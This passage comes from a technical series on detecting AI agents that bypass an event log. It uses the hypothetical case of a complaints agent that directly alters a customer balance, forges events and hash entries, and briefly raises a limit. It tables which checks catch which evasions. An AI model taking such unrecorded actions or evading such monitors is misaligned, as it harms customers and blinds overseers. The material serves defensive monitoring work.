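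An administrator can switch off each built-in tool in Microsoft's SQL MCP Server. *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* describes how to register a stored procedure, a program kept inside the database, as a tool with its own name. A shop with its event store in SQL Server could switch off the tools that write rows and register a procedure that runs the six checks and appends the event. By contrast, Cockroach Labs, which makes the CockroachDB database, ships an MCP server that is read-only until someone enables its write tools.

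### ESAA, where agents only propose changes

Some researchers have built the separation between proposing and writing into the agent's own framework. The architecture that dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, describes for coding agents gives them no write access to the project or its log. One task goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator, an ordinary program, picks the next task and sends the agent a short view of the project, computed from the log.
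2. The agent returns a structured intention, a JSON object with the task, the actor, an idempotency key and the file changes it proposes.
3. The orchestrator checks the object against a schema and against a contract that lists what this kind of task may do. If a check fails, it logs a rejection.
4. It appends the accepted intention to the log.
5. It writes the files.
6. It recomputes the roadmap, a projection that lists the tasks and their status.
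7. It replays the log, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result, and compares it with the hash stored in the roadmap file.

The paper's abstract puts the append before the file write, but its implementation section reverses them. The order matters if the program crashes between the two steps. If the append came first, the log contains an intention that the orchestrator can still carry out. If the write came first, a file has changed without an event in the log, so the orchestrator itself has bypassed the log.

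The last step would also miss some direct edits. In the published pseudocode, the hash includes the list of tasks but not the contents of the project's files, so a direct edit to a source file would pass. A change to a task's status in the roadmap file would also pass if the stored hash stayed the same, because the code never hashes the file's current contents.

In one of Dos Santos Filho's two case studies, three coding tools built a landing page in 9 tasks and 49 events. In the other, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours and produced 86 events. The dashboard was unfinished, with 31 of 50 tasks done and 8 of 15 phases complete, although the abstract describes both runs as successful. Its log has only 30 completion events for the 31 finished tasks. The log also uses a reduced set of event types that omits file writes, on the grounds that readers can infer them. For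 the shop, that would be like logging "complaint closed" and leaving out the credit.

The orchestrator rejected no output in either project. The paper takes this as a sign that the strict format kept the agents within the protocol, which is plausible. But neither study tested containment, since no agent is known to have tried anything forbidden. In the landing page project, the tools also simulated the orchestrator's behaviour. A test would need an agent that deliberately proposes a forbidden change, such as a patch to the log itself. The published schema would allow that patch, because agents may propose changes to the folder that holds the log, so only the contracts could stop it.

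One follow-up, *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), requires the agent to restate the status it believes a task has, and the orchestrator rejects the output if that status is out of date. This is a version check with a value that the model types, which Zheng and colleagues found to be the weaker form. *ESAA-Security* includes only a plan for an evaluation. For commercial agents that cannot follow the protocol, another follow-up, *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), converts the agents' own logs into events afterwards. This gives the next agent a useful history, but the program cannot refuse actions that have already happened.

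### Recording a step before taking it

A credit correction needs only one write, because recording the event makes the correction. A refund to a bank card needs two, one in the payment company's system and one in the log, and no database transaction covers both.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which a single program, the sequencer, writes each agent's log. The sequencer uses the log to work out the next steps, such as a tool call or a letter to another agent, and stores records of those steps before starting them. After a crash, the next run reads the log and closes whatever the previous run left open.

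For A-17, the refund command would first append "refund requested 120" with an idempotency key. A separate program would then call the payment company with that key and append "refund issued 120" after receiving an answer. The balance stays at 380 throughout because the money goes to the card.

| Moment of the crash | What the log contains | What the restarted program does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first event | Nothing | Nothing, because no money has moved |
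| After the first event, before the call | An open request | Sends the refund |
| After the call, before the second event | An open request, although the customer has the money | Sends the refund again with the same key |

In the last two cases the log looks the same, so the program can't tell whether the customer already has the 120. Repeating the call is safe only if the payment company recognises the key and returns the first refund instead of paying again. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M cannot make outside services act exactly once. If the payment company does not support such keys, the restarted program should leave the request open and have an employee look up the refund in the payment company's records.

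## Checking projections against the event store

The complaints agent now works through commands and can no longer write to the balance table, but the table may still contain rows that it changed earlier. An emergency login, a migration or a password that the inventory missed can also change a row at any time. To find such changes, the shop has to recompute its projections from the log and compare them with the stored ones at the same position. The two have diverged for A-17, where the table contains 430 and the log gives 380.

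### Computing the table a second time

The most thorough check recomputes the whole table from the log and compares the result with the table in use.

1. Copy the live balance table and read the projector's position in the same database transaction.
2. Create an empty shadow table with the same columns under another name.
3. Replay the log into the shadow table from the first event, and stop at the position from step 1.
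4. Put both copies into a canonical form, in which equal data always looks the same.
5. Compare the copies row by row.
6. Classify each difference and look for its cause.

Until now, positions 1 and 2 have counted only A-17's events. Checking the whole table requires a position in the entire log, across all accounts. The projector should save this position in the same transaction as the rows it changes, as Part 2 of May's series recommends. Otherwise, the copy in step 1 could contain a position that doesn't match its rows.

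The shadow table needs its own name because many rebuild commands start by emptying the target table, including the one described in *Treat Projection Rebuilds as a Deployment Strategy*, a guide for the Python framework Protean. Running that command on the live table would delete the 430 the shop was looking for. The replay also needs its own subscriber name. *Projection Rebuild*, from the maker of the Orisun event store, says that the replay's saved position can otherwise collide with the live projector's. Some tools combine these steps. DeQL, a language for event-sourced systems, has a command, described in *Inspect Projection*, that runs a projection's logic on real events and writes the result to a separate table.

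For step 5, one query is enough if both copies are in the same database:

```
SELECT account, l.balance AS live, s.balance AS shadow
FROM live_copy AS l
FULL JOIN shadow_balances AS s USING (account)
WHERE (l.balance, l.position)
      IS DISTINCT FROM (s.balance, s.position);
```

The result might look like this:

| Account | Live | Shadow | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-17 | 430 | 380 | Altered |
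| A-52 | 200 | No row | Added |
| A-88 | No row | 75 | Deleted |

The full join keeps accounts that exist in only one of the tables. An ordinary join drops them, including every row that an agent invented or deleted. The comparison script in Anhaia's *Rebuild a CQRS Read Model With Zero Downtime* has this gap. It is meant to catch errors in new projector code when a new table replaces an old one, and in that case most rows exist in both tables. If used to search for direct writes, it would have missed A-52 and A-88.

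### Stopping at the same position

The replay has to stop at the live table's position, not at the end of the log. Suppose the projector has reached position 10,000 while the log has grown to 10,040. If the replay runs to the end, the shadow table includes 40 events that the live table lacks, and the comparison flags every row those events touched. That could add 40 accounts to the list alongside A-17, and an engineer who gets a list that long every night will soon stop reading it.

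Unequal positions can also hide a bypass. Suppose an employee grants A-17 a credit of 50 at position 10,020. At position 10,040 the log gives 430, the same number the agent wrote into the live row, so the comparison finds no difference. Moments later the projector adds the 50 to the live row, and the customer sees 480.

DecisionGraph, a system that logs decisions and the policies behind them, can stop a replay at a chosen log position, according to its *BEAM Projection Replay Behavior*. It also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of a projection's contents, and stores the position with it so that operators compare only digests from the same position. If a store can't stop a replay at a chosen position, the shop can pause its projector, let the shadow table catch up, compare it with the live table and resume the projector. Customers see slightly old balances during the pause.

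Tools for comparing ordinary databases have the same problem. pgEdge, which runs PostgreSQL on several servers at once, makes a tool that checks whether the servers' copies of a table agree. Its *Table Diff Architecture* warns that "concurrent writes during a run can appear as drift", and recommends running the comparison during quiet periods or on parts of the table that no longer change. A team with an event log does not have to wait for a quiet period, because it can recompute its table as of any position in the log.

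### Canonical form

Two tables can contain the same data in different forms, such as 380 and 380.00, times in different time zones, or lists in different orders. The check converts these to one form and leaves out columns that must differ, such as the time when the projector wrote the row.

Anhaia's script sorts each order's items before comparing them, and Anhaia advises tolerating small differences in the update time. The sort uses only the product code, so an order with two lines for the same product can still cause a false alarm.

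An agent can change any column left out of the comparison without being detected. Anhaia also advises ignoring the row's event number, because the old and new tables may not have reached the same event. In the shop's check, both copies are at the same position, so the comparison should include the row's position. An agent could leave A-17's balance at 380 and change only its position from 2 to 3. The balance would still be right, but a projector that skips positions it has already handled would ignore the customer's next purchase.

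### The cost for a million accounts

Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000,000 accounts, and somebody has altered 20 rows. The replay is the slowest part of the check. In Anhaia's example, rebuilding a table of 84 million orders takes about three hours.

A sample avoids most of this work, because an event store can usually return the events of one account without reading the others. The engineer picks *n* of the *N* accounts at random, recomputes their balances and compares them with the live rows. Each of the *d* altered rows has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of being left out of the sample. Treating the rows as independent, which is close enough here, gives:

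chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

| Accounts checked | Chance of finding at least one of 20 altered rows | Chance of finding a single altered row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 64% | 5% |
| 150,000 | 96% | 15% |

Sampling therefore works for detecting frequent errors, but not for finding one wrong balance. A new sample of 10,000 every night would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of the 20 altered rows within 30 nights, if they stay altered that long. Finding the first would take five or six nights on average.

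The engineer has to sample accounts from both the log and the live table, because deleted rows are missing from the live table and invented accounts are missing from the log. The shop can also check all the accounts most likely to be wrong, without sampling. The complaints agent handles about fifty complaints a day, so recomputing those accounts takes almost no time. It would have found the 430 on A-17 the same evening.

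If the shop replays everything, hashes can shorten the comparison. The engineer divides the accounts into 1,000 buckets of about 1,000 rows each and computes one hash per bucket in both tables. The 20 altered rows are in at most 20 buckets, so after comparing 1,000 pairs of hashes, the engineer has to compare at most about 20,000 of the 1,000,000 accounts individually.

pgEdge's tool works this way with blocks of 100,000 rows, and it splits a block that differs into smaller ones before it fetches any rows. In the sample run in pgEdge's *table-diff*, it hashed 177 ranges in about two seconds, found 2 that differed, and traced them to 99 rows. The tool stops collecting differences at a configurable limit, and the manual says to treat such a result as partial. An engineer who overlooks that warning could repair the rows on the list and miss the rest. The open-source tool in data-diff's *Technical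 explanation* follows the same plan between different database products.

Hashing reduces the work of comparing the tables, but you still have to replay the events to build the shadow table and read every row of both tables to compute the hashes. It is useful when the tables are on different servers, because only the hashes cross the network. If both are in the shop's PostgreSQL database, a join of a million rows usually takes seconds, and hashing in buckets has little benefit.

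The shop can avoid a full replay every night by keeping the shadow table and applying only the new events. This misses later changes to events already included in the shadow table. If an agent changes event 2 from 120 to 70 after it has been included, both tables still contain 380, and only the next full replay reveals the difference. The shop therefore still needs an occasional full replay, perhaps monthly.

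### Two faster checks

A nightly replay leaves a false balance in place for up to a day. Two cheaper checks can run much more often.

The projector can write a keyed checksum into each row. This is a short value computed from the row's contents and a secret key, so only a program with the key can produce it. For A-17, it would cover the account, the balance and the position, here with HMAC, a standard method:

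checksum = HMAC(key, "A-17 | 380 | 2")

If the agent changes 380 to 430, the checksum no longer matches. A program that holds the key can find the changed row by reading the table, without replaying any events. The key has to be stored where the agent can't read it. A checksum without a key would offer no protection, because the agent could recompute it after changing the row.

This check misses deleted rows, because deleting A-17 also deletes its checksum. It also misses an old row, such as "500 as of position 1", if the agent puts it back with its original checksum. To catch both, the program has to compare the accounts and their positions with the log.

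A projector that subtracts from the stored balance can make a false balance look valid. If the row falsely shows 430 and the customer spends 30, the projector writes 400 with a valid checksum, although 400 is also wrong. The projector must verify the old checksum before it uses the old balance, and raise an alarm if they do not match.

The other check raises an alarm whenever any login except the projector's changes the table. In PostgreSQL, a trigger can do this:

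```
CREATE FUNCTION report_foreign_write() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  IF session_user <> 'projector' THEN
    INSERT INTO table_alarms (login, operation, statement)
    VALUES (session_user, TG_OP, current_query());
  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER foreign_write
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE OR TRUNCATE ON balances
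FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION report_foreign_write();
```

`session_user` is the login that opened the connection, even if the connection has since switched to another role. For A-17, the alarm contains the agent's login and the full statement that set the balance to 430. A separate program should copy the alarms to another system promptly, because the table's owner can switch off the trigger. Planned migrations also set off the trigger. The engineer can match those alarms to the release system's records, which is safer than disabling the trigger during each migration.

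An agent that finds the projector's password can change the row without raising the login alarm, because the alarm misses any write made with the projector's login. The checksum would still reveal the change, unless its key is in the same settings file as the password.

| What the agent does | Nightly rebuild and comparison | Row checksum | Login alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets A-17 to 430 with its own login | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
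| Deletes A-17's row with its own login | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Sets A-17 to 430 with the projector's login, without the key | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Sets A-17 to 430 and back to 380 the same afternoon | Misses it | Finds it only while the row is wrong | Finds it |
| Changes the projector's code to add 50 for A-17 | Misses it if the replay runs the changed code | Misses it | Misses it |

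The fourth case matters because a statement for 430 may have gone out in the meantime. For the last case, the shop can run the replay with the most recent version of the projector that a person reviewed, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### The change stream as an event log

Databases write every change to an internal journal, which they use to recover after a crash. Change data capture (CDC) turns this journal into a stream of row changes that other programs can read. The stream includes writes by any login, so the shop may be tempted to use it as the event log. The log would then include every direct write to the database, and the shop would not need commands or projections to agree with anything.

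The stream entry for the agent's write contains the table name "balances", the account A-17 and the new balance, 430. By default, PostgreSQL leaves out the old balance, but an administrator can change that. The entry doesn't show whether the 50 was a goodwill credit, a typing error or a theft. The article *Building Event-Driven Systems That Can Recover With Confidence* says "CDC tells you what changed" and lists what a team still has to supply, such as which duplicate events to ignore and which rules prove that a rebuild worked.

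The larger problem is that the check becomes circular. If the shop replays the change stream, it gets 430, because the stream recorded the agent's write like any other. The comparison therefore passes whatever anyone has done to the table. The log would be complete for this database but no longer valid, because no command handler has checked the entries. It would also omit a refund that the agent made through the payment company.

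The change stream is still useful alongside a real event log. pgEdge's *Merkle Tree Architecture* describes a tree of stored hashes, in which each parent combines the hashes below it and the root covers the whole table. pgEdge's tool reads the change stream only to find which blocks have changed, then recomputes their hashes. If two roots match, the tables match. If not, the tool follows the differing branches down to the rows.

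The shop can also use the stream to detect direct writes, even those made with the projector's password. For each changed row in the balance table, a monitor checks that the row's position has gone up and that the log has an event for that account at the new position. It raises an alarm if either check fails. The agent's statement set the balance to 430 and left the position at 2, so it fails the first check. If the agent had also written position 3, it would have failed the second, since A-17 has no third event. A rebuild that empties the live table would set off the alarm for every account, which is another reason to rebuild under a different name.

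### Finding the cause of a difference

A difference between the live table and the shadow table does not prove a bypass, and the error may be in the shadow table.

| Cause | Example on A-17 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | The row contains 500 as of position 1, and the log gives 380 as of position 2. | The difference disappears when the projector catches up. |
| Projector bug | An older version of the code subtracted the 120 twice, so the row contains 260. | A replay with the old code also gives 260. |
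| Changed event format | The current code can't read event 2, so the shadow table contains 500 and the live row 380. | The replay reports a skipped event. |
| Non-deterministic code | The projector converts amounts at today's exchange rate. | Two replays on different days differ. |
| Bypass | The row contains 430, and the log gives 380. | None of the other tests explains the difference. |

The engineer should check for lag first because it is the easiest to rule out. DecisionGraph's *Operations Runbook and Reproducibility* gives the same advice. DecisionGraph also refuses to answer queries from a projection that is behind the log, according to its *Projection and Replay Semantics*.

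A changed event format can make the shadow table wrong instead of the live one. When programmers rename fields or split one event type into two, functions called upcasters translate the old events into the new form. If an upcaster is missing, the replay may skip events that the projector handled correctly years ago. Protean counts the skipped events and logs the type and position of each. The check is inconclusive for any account with skipped events. Protean also lets administrators delete old events, and a replay then covers only the remaining events.

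The rows that a projector bug gets wrong usually have something in common. Anhaia names a forgotten event type as the most common cause of differences, typically one that occurs only a couple of times a month, such as a refund. The engineer can list the event types in each differing account's history and look for one that they all share. A bypass often affects a single row, but an agent's script could change thousands of rows in a regular pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. The replay with the old code is a better test.

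Under DecisionGraph's runbook, operators test for non-deterministic code by rebuilding the projections in a clean environment, recording the digests, and repeating this in a second environment. Differing digests block a release. Code that looks up the current exchange rate might get the same rate in two replays run within an hour, so the second replay should run on another day.

Some projector faults do not show up in the comparison. For example, a replay with the same code would reproduce the invented business rule from Part 3 of May's series.

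The remaining differences are suspected bypasses, though not all of them come from agents. Protean describes a developer who adds subtotal, tax and shipping columns to an orders table, then fills them with one SQL statement that copies the total into the subtotal and sets tax and shipping to zero. A comparison would flag every order with tax or shipping, because the events hold the real figures. To trace a suspected bypass, the engineer can look for a login alarm, an entry in the change stream, and the agent's tool calls from the same minutes.

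Buildmere's *Are We Drifting?*, a blog series by a software team, recommends skipping this work. The team treats the log as right by definition, so when a projection disagrees with it, they rebuild the projection without investigating. This suits Buildmere, where a single program writes the log and the projections track tickets and code reviews inside a development team. For A-17, rebuilding would remove the promised 50 and the only sign that an agent had write access. Before rebuilding, the shop should at least save both versions of each differing row, with the position and the version of the projector's code.

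### Whizbang's event digests

Two existing systems include automatic consistency checks that an engineer might take for protection against direct writes.

Whizbang is a framework for systems in which several services exchange events. Each service stores its own copy of the events it receives and builds its own projections from them. Whizbang's *Stream Integrity (Cross-Service Anti-Entropy & Repair)* describes the incident that led to its cross-service check. A storage fault made one service drop thousands of events. No program reported an error, and weeks passed before someone noticed that two counts on the screen disagreed. Rebuilding that service's projections and comparing them with its own event store would not have revealed the gap, because both lacked the same events.

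Whizbang compares the event stores of different services with each other. For each event type and stream, a service hashes the identifier of every event and combines the hashes with XOR into a digest, so the order of the events does not affect the result. A receiving service compares its digests with those of the origin, the service that produced the events, first by type and then by stream. If it has fewer events than the origin, it asks the origin to resend the missing ones.

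The digests cover which events exist, but not what they contain. According to its documentation, Whizbang does not verify event contents because the same event may legitimately have a different form in another service. The check also excludes "read-model content verification". The framework checks only whether the service has all the events and whether the projector has processed them, on the reasoning that a rebuild gives the right projection if both are true.

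If the agent sets A-17's balance to 430, all of Whizbang's checks still pass, because both services have events 1 and 2, the digests match, and the projector has reached position 2. The checks also pass if the agent changes the 120 in event 2 to 70, since the event keeps its identifier. The design is sound for its purpose, finding lost deliveries between services that trust each other.

Whizbang detects one kind of direct write, an event that the agent inserts with SQL. The framework updates a table of digests whenever it stores an event, and a regular sweep recomputes the digests from the stored events. After such an insert, the recomputed digest differs from the one in the table, which the documentation calls a sign of an "unaccounted write path". The sweep raises an alarm and then corrects the table to match the store, so the next sweep finds no difference. If nobody follows up on the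 alarm, the other services may request the inserted event as missing and store it too.

The shop could also model its own alarms on Whizbang's. In an early version of the framework, services reported every difference again in each cycle, which overloaded a shared database server. Whizbang now repeats the report of an unchanged difference at most once an hour, reports a changed difference immediately, and stops requesting a repair after eight failed attempts.

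### ActiveGraph's strict replay

Nakajima's framework for event-sourced agents, ActiveGraph, projects its log into a graph of objects and relations. Functions called behaviours react to changes in the graph, may call a model or a tool, and add new events to the log. In strict mode, a replay runs the behaviours again, compares the events they produce with the recorded ones, and stops with an error at the first event that differs. Nakajima calls a strict replay without errors "a proof that the run is reproducible".

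A strict replay compares events with events and starts from a fresh graph, so an outside change to the stored graph should not affect the replay. By default there is little danger of such a change, because the graph is in the running program's memory. But FalkorDB's *Beyond In-Memory Graphs* describes an extension that moves the graph into a database so that other programs can query it. The article describes these programs as read-only, but its setup example connects with only a host name and a port. *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)* (Nakajima, 2026), a write-up of a talk, states that programs may query the graph but never edit its state directly, since replay cannot reconstruct such changes. This rule is an instruction to programmers, and a program with write access to the database can break it.

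If A-17 were an object in such a graph and an outside program changed its balance from 380 to 430, the outcome would depend on what happened next:

- **No behaviour reads the balance.** The recorded events are the same as without the change, and strict replay passes.
- **A behaviour puts the balance into a prompt for a model.** The log contains a hash of the prompt with 430. The replay produces a prompt with 380, the hashes differ, and strict replay stops there.
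- **A behaviour only checks whether the balance is at least 100.** The answer is yes for both numbers, so the events match and strict replay passes.

Strict replay can therefore detect the write only through its effects on later events. The error then points to the model request, not the write, which may have happened hours earlier. Permissive mode, the default for loading a run, would make a new model call in the second case instead of reporting an error.

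This is a deduction from the design, and neither Nakajima nor FalkorDB reports trying it. An engineer could test it in an afternoon:

1. Record a run with the graph in FalkorDB.
2. Change the balance of A-17 in the graph through a separate connection.
3. Run a strict replay, which should pass.
4. Replay the same log into a second graph with another name, and compare the two graphs. The balance of A-17 should differ.
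5. Repeat the test with a behaviour that sends the balance to a model after the change. Strict replay should now fail.

FalkorDB's article shows how to do the replay in step 4 with a few lines of code. The replay uses a separate graph name because replaying into the original graph could overwrite the 430. If step 3 fails, the framework checks more than its documentation describes.

Comparing the graphs themselves finds the write in all three cases, as long as the write is still there. Among the systems here, DecisionGraph comes closest to this because its digests cover the projections. It updates the digests as it processes events, so a stored digest may be older than a direct write, and the engineer has to recompute it from the live table. ESAA's hash of its task list has a similar weakness.

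### Planting test writes

The shop can measure how well its check works by making direct writes on purpose and counting how many the check finds. An engineer creates a few hundred test accounts through the normal commands, so that they have real events, and then changes some of their rows with SQL. The engineer records every change somewhere the check does not use. The check must treat these accounts like all others, and the person who reads its reports should not know when the writes happen or which rows they affect.

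If the engineer plants 60 writes and the check finds all of them, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the check misses at most about 5% of such writes. The calculation is the same as for the 60 bare SQL statements in the Maryland experiment. One miss in 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%. Getting the limit below 1% would take at least 299 planted writes, with all of them found.

The limit applies only to the kinds of write that the engineer planted. If all 60 changed a balance, the test provides no evidence about deleted rows, and a check that uses an ordinary join would miss those and still pass. A better set includes altered balances, altered positions, added rows, deleted rows, old rows put back, and writes made with the projector's login. If the set has ten of each and the check catches all 60, the limit is still about 5% for the mixture, but about 26% for each kind. Lowering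 it to about 5% for each kind would take 60 of each, or 360 writes, which a script can make in a few minutes.

The engineer should also spread the writes over the day. If they all happen just before the nightly check, the test won't cover a wrong balance that an overwriting projector corrects a few hours later. The same script can also delay the projector, run a harmless migration and replay an old event format to count the check's false alarms.

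## Finding unrecorded changes that no projection shows

Recomputing the balance table and comparing it with the live one only finds changes that make the two differ. Some bypasses affect both copies equally or neither. Suppose A-17 has three events (a grant of 500 and purchases of 120 and 30), so the log gives a balance of 350. Each of the following would pass the comparison:

- The agent inserts "credit correction granted 50" into the event store with SQL. The projector adds 50 to the live row and the replay adds 50 to the shadow row, so both contain 400.
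- The agent raises the goodwill limit for a moment so that the handler accepts a credit of 50. The grant has a proper event, and no projection contains the limit.
- The agent refunds 120 to the customer's bank card through the payment company. Both tables still contain 350.

To find these changes, the shop has to compare the log with records other than its own projections.

### A hash chain over the event store

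A hash chain reveals edits to old events because each event's hash depends on the hash of the event before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that checks agents' tool calls and logs its decisions in such a chain. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the service computes with SHA-256 from the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's contents in a canonical form.

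SHA-256 values have 64 characters, so this example uses a simpler rule, which keeps the last three digits of a sum:

hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + amount + position)

| Position | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit granted 500 | 7 × 0 + 500 + 1 = 501 | 501 |
| 2 | Credit spent 120 | 7 × 501 + 120 + 2 = 3,629 | 629 |
| 3 | Credit spent 30 | 7 × 629 + 30 + 3 = 4,436 | 436 |

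If the agent changes the 120 to 70, the calculation for position 2 gives 579, but the stored hash is 629. If the agent replaces the 629 with 579, position 3 should have the hash 086, but it still has 436. If the agent replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, and only a copy of the old 436 would reveal the edit. With the simple rule, somebody could also find another edit that leaves the hash unchanged, which is practically impossible with SHA-256.

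The shop therefore has to save the latest hash and its position where the agent can't change them. The service in *aiAuthZ* returns its latest hash on request, so its operators can put it in storage that can't be overwritten or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that regularly commits such hashes to a blockchain. The shop could use a small program with its own login to read the latest hash and its position every minute and store both in a separate cloud account. The program should also recompute the chain and check that the hash at position 3 is still 436.

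The saved hash also reveals when events are missing from the end of the chain. If the agent deletes the purchase of 30, the remaining two events form a valid chain, but the shop has a saved hash for a third. An agent could still escape the check by editing an event within a minute of its arrival, before the shop saves the next hash.

Customers can ask a shop to erase their personal data, but erasing it would break a simple hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a digest of each row's contents instead of the contents themselves, so the service can clear the contents after a set period and the chain still verifies. The service adds a row to the chain to record the clearing.

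### What a valid chain leaves open

A chain shows that nobody has changed or reordered the events since they entered it. It doesn't show that a command handler checked them. When the agent inserts the false credit of 50 at position 4, it can calculate the next hash itself:

7 × 436 + 50 + 4 = 3,106, so the hash is 106

The chain verifies, and the next save stores 106 as the latest hash. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation would stop an agent that has only a database login from producing a valid hash. A valid hash would then show that the event came from a program with the key, but not that the program applied the right rules.

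Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain against a program that writes false records in *Hearsay*. They added the chain to the log kept by the harness, or agent framework, of the coding agent aider. They then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

### Rechecking stored events

The shop can look for events that skipped the command handler by reapplying the handler's rules to the stored events. A program reads A-17's events in order and computes the balance before each one. The purchase of 120 passes because the balance was 500, and the purchase of 30 passes because the balance was 380. The credit of 50 at position 4 fails because it exceeds the limit of 25 and has no manager's approval.

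The program must check each event against the rules that applied at the time. If the shop raised its limit from 25 to 60 in March, a credit of 50 from February is still wrong. The shop needs a dated history of its rules, such as "goodwill limit changed" events. This also catches the agent that briefly raised the limit, because the history contains no such change and the program applies the limit of 25. If a rule depended on information that no longer exists, such as a deleted email, the program should report the event as unchecked.

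A false credit of 20 would satisfy all the rules, so the program looks for it by trying to match every event to the command that caused it. Before carrying out a command, the command service records it, with the idempotency key, account, amount and login, in a place the agent can't write to. An event with no matching entry is suspect. If an entry has no event, the service may have crashed, another event may have arrived first, or somebody may have deleted the event.

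The service has to write this entry before it appends the event. If it did so afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a real event that looks forged.

The match must cover the amount and any approval as well as the key. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrate the need to check approvals with a constructed case about a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window under an employee's name. The log of the server that issues approvals is complete for the period but contains no approval for that email, so Zhao and colleagues count the email as a violation. On A-17, an agent with SQL access can write "approved_by: manager/ruiz" into a forged event. The checking program should therefore look up the approval in the system where Ruiz would have given it and compare the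 account and the amount.

| What the agent does | Hash chain with saved hashes | Rules applied again | Match with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the purchase of 120 to 70 | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Deletes the purchase of 30 | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Inserts a credit of 50 with a correct hash | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Inserts a credit of 20 with a correct hash | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
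| Raises the limit, then sends a valid command for 50 | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |

The match finds the most unrecorded changes, but it depends on the command service's entries. If the agent can write to those entries too, only the chain and the rules are left to find the changes.

### Comparing declared and actual configuration

Few teams record changes to servers, storage volumes and logins as events. Many instead use files to describe what should exist, and a program compares those files with what does exist. Engineers call any difference between the two "drift".

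Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates infrastructure from such files. HashiCorp's *Health* describes a periodic check in the hosted version. Terraform reads the current state of the infrastructure and works out what it would have to change to match the files, but does not make the changes. Suppose the shop's files set 30 days of backups for the volume with the receipts, and the agent then changes three things:

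| Change by the agent | In the files | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps backups for 1 day instead of 30 | 30 days | Drift |
| Switches off the volume's deletion protection | Not mentioned | No drift |
| Creates a new cloud login | Not mentioned | No drift |

HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* acknowledges that the check ignores settings the files leave out and can't detect resources created outside Terraform, such as new logins. An engineer can close the first gap by declaring the setting, even if the default is acceptable.

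Terraform also pauses the check when the latest run ended in an error or was cancelled, and resumes it only after a successful run. Starting a run cancels a check in progress. An agent that starts runs frequently, or leaves a failed one behind, could therefore prevent the checks unintentionally. The shop should raise an alarm if it hasn't received a result for a day.

Argo CD does similar work for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on groups of servers. According to its *Overview*, Argo CD continuously compares the running applications with files in a Git repository, which keeps every version of a file, and marks any application that differs as "OutOfSync". By default, it does not undo changes made directly to the running system, but its *Automated Sync Policy* describes a self-heal option that does. This option repairs the setting quickly, but it can remove the evidence before anybody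 looks, as rebuilding a projection can, so the shop should save the difference first.

Both tools depend on the files in Git being right. An agent that can edit those files can change the declared and actual state together, and the check will then report no drift.

Finding undeclared resources requires a separate search. Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* describes an optional warning about resources that belong to no application. The warning covers only resources inside a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes system), so it would miss a permission that applies to the whole system.

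Terraform can also search a cloud account and mark the resources it finds as managed, unmanaged or unknown. HashiCorp's *Search and import resources* warns that one query may not return everything, because the results depend on the login's permissions, the region and the resource types selected. The shop should repeat the search for every account and region, including those it doesn't use, and look for items absent from the previous search.

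### Matching the cloud company's audit log

All these comparisons cover only the present state. If the agent deletes a volume and a manager restores it the next day, the files and the infrastructure match again. The cloud provider's audit log, which lists the requests the provider received, still contains both changes.

To compare the audit log with the shop's commands, the programs that carry out commands have to send an identifier with every request. Suppose the audit log has 400 changes for one week, and 388 have an identifier that also appears in the shop's command records. An engineer sorts the remaining 12 by login and time:

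| Changes | Source | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The cloud company's backup program | The log shows the cloud company's own account | Expected, so the engineer adds a rule for them |
| 3 | An old release script | The release records list the same changes | Expected, but the script must send identifiers |
| 2 | The emergency login | Two employees released it, and the session record agrees | Known, but the engineer checks for missing events |
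| 1 | The agent's token for restarts | The restart service has a matching entry | Allowed without an event |
| 1 | An old token for the whole account | None | Suspected bypass |

The last change cut the receipts volume's backups from 30 days to 1. The engineer now has a time, a token and a network address to follow up.

A known identifier doesn't prove that the command caused the change, because an agent can reuse any old identifier it can read. So the script should check that the change fits the command, too. For example, the identifier of a credit grant should never appear on the deletion of a volume. The script can also look for commands with no change in the audit log, which may have failed silently.

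Some entries will remain undecided. In the case from Zhao and colleagues, one email has no identifier, and the approval server's log for that hour is lost. An approval may have existed, so the researchers class the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate problem. The shop's engineer needs the same category, because classing such a change as harmless or as a bypass would be a guess.

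The audit log, such as CloudTrail in Amazon's cloud, needs protection as well. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that contains the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest file. AWS provides a command that checks this chain from the newest file backwards. If a digest file is missing or invalid, the command can't validate the logs for that period. By default, CloudTrail doesn't record changes to individual files in storage, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a file wasn't changed unless an administrator has turned on that logging.

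### Reconciling with other companies' records

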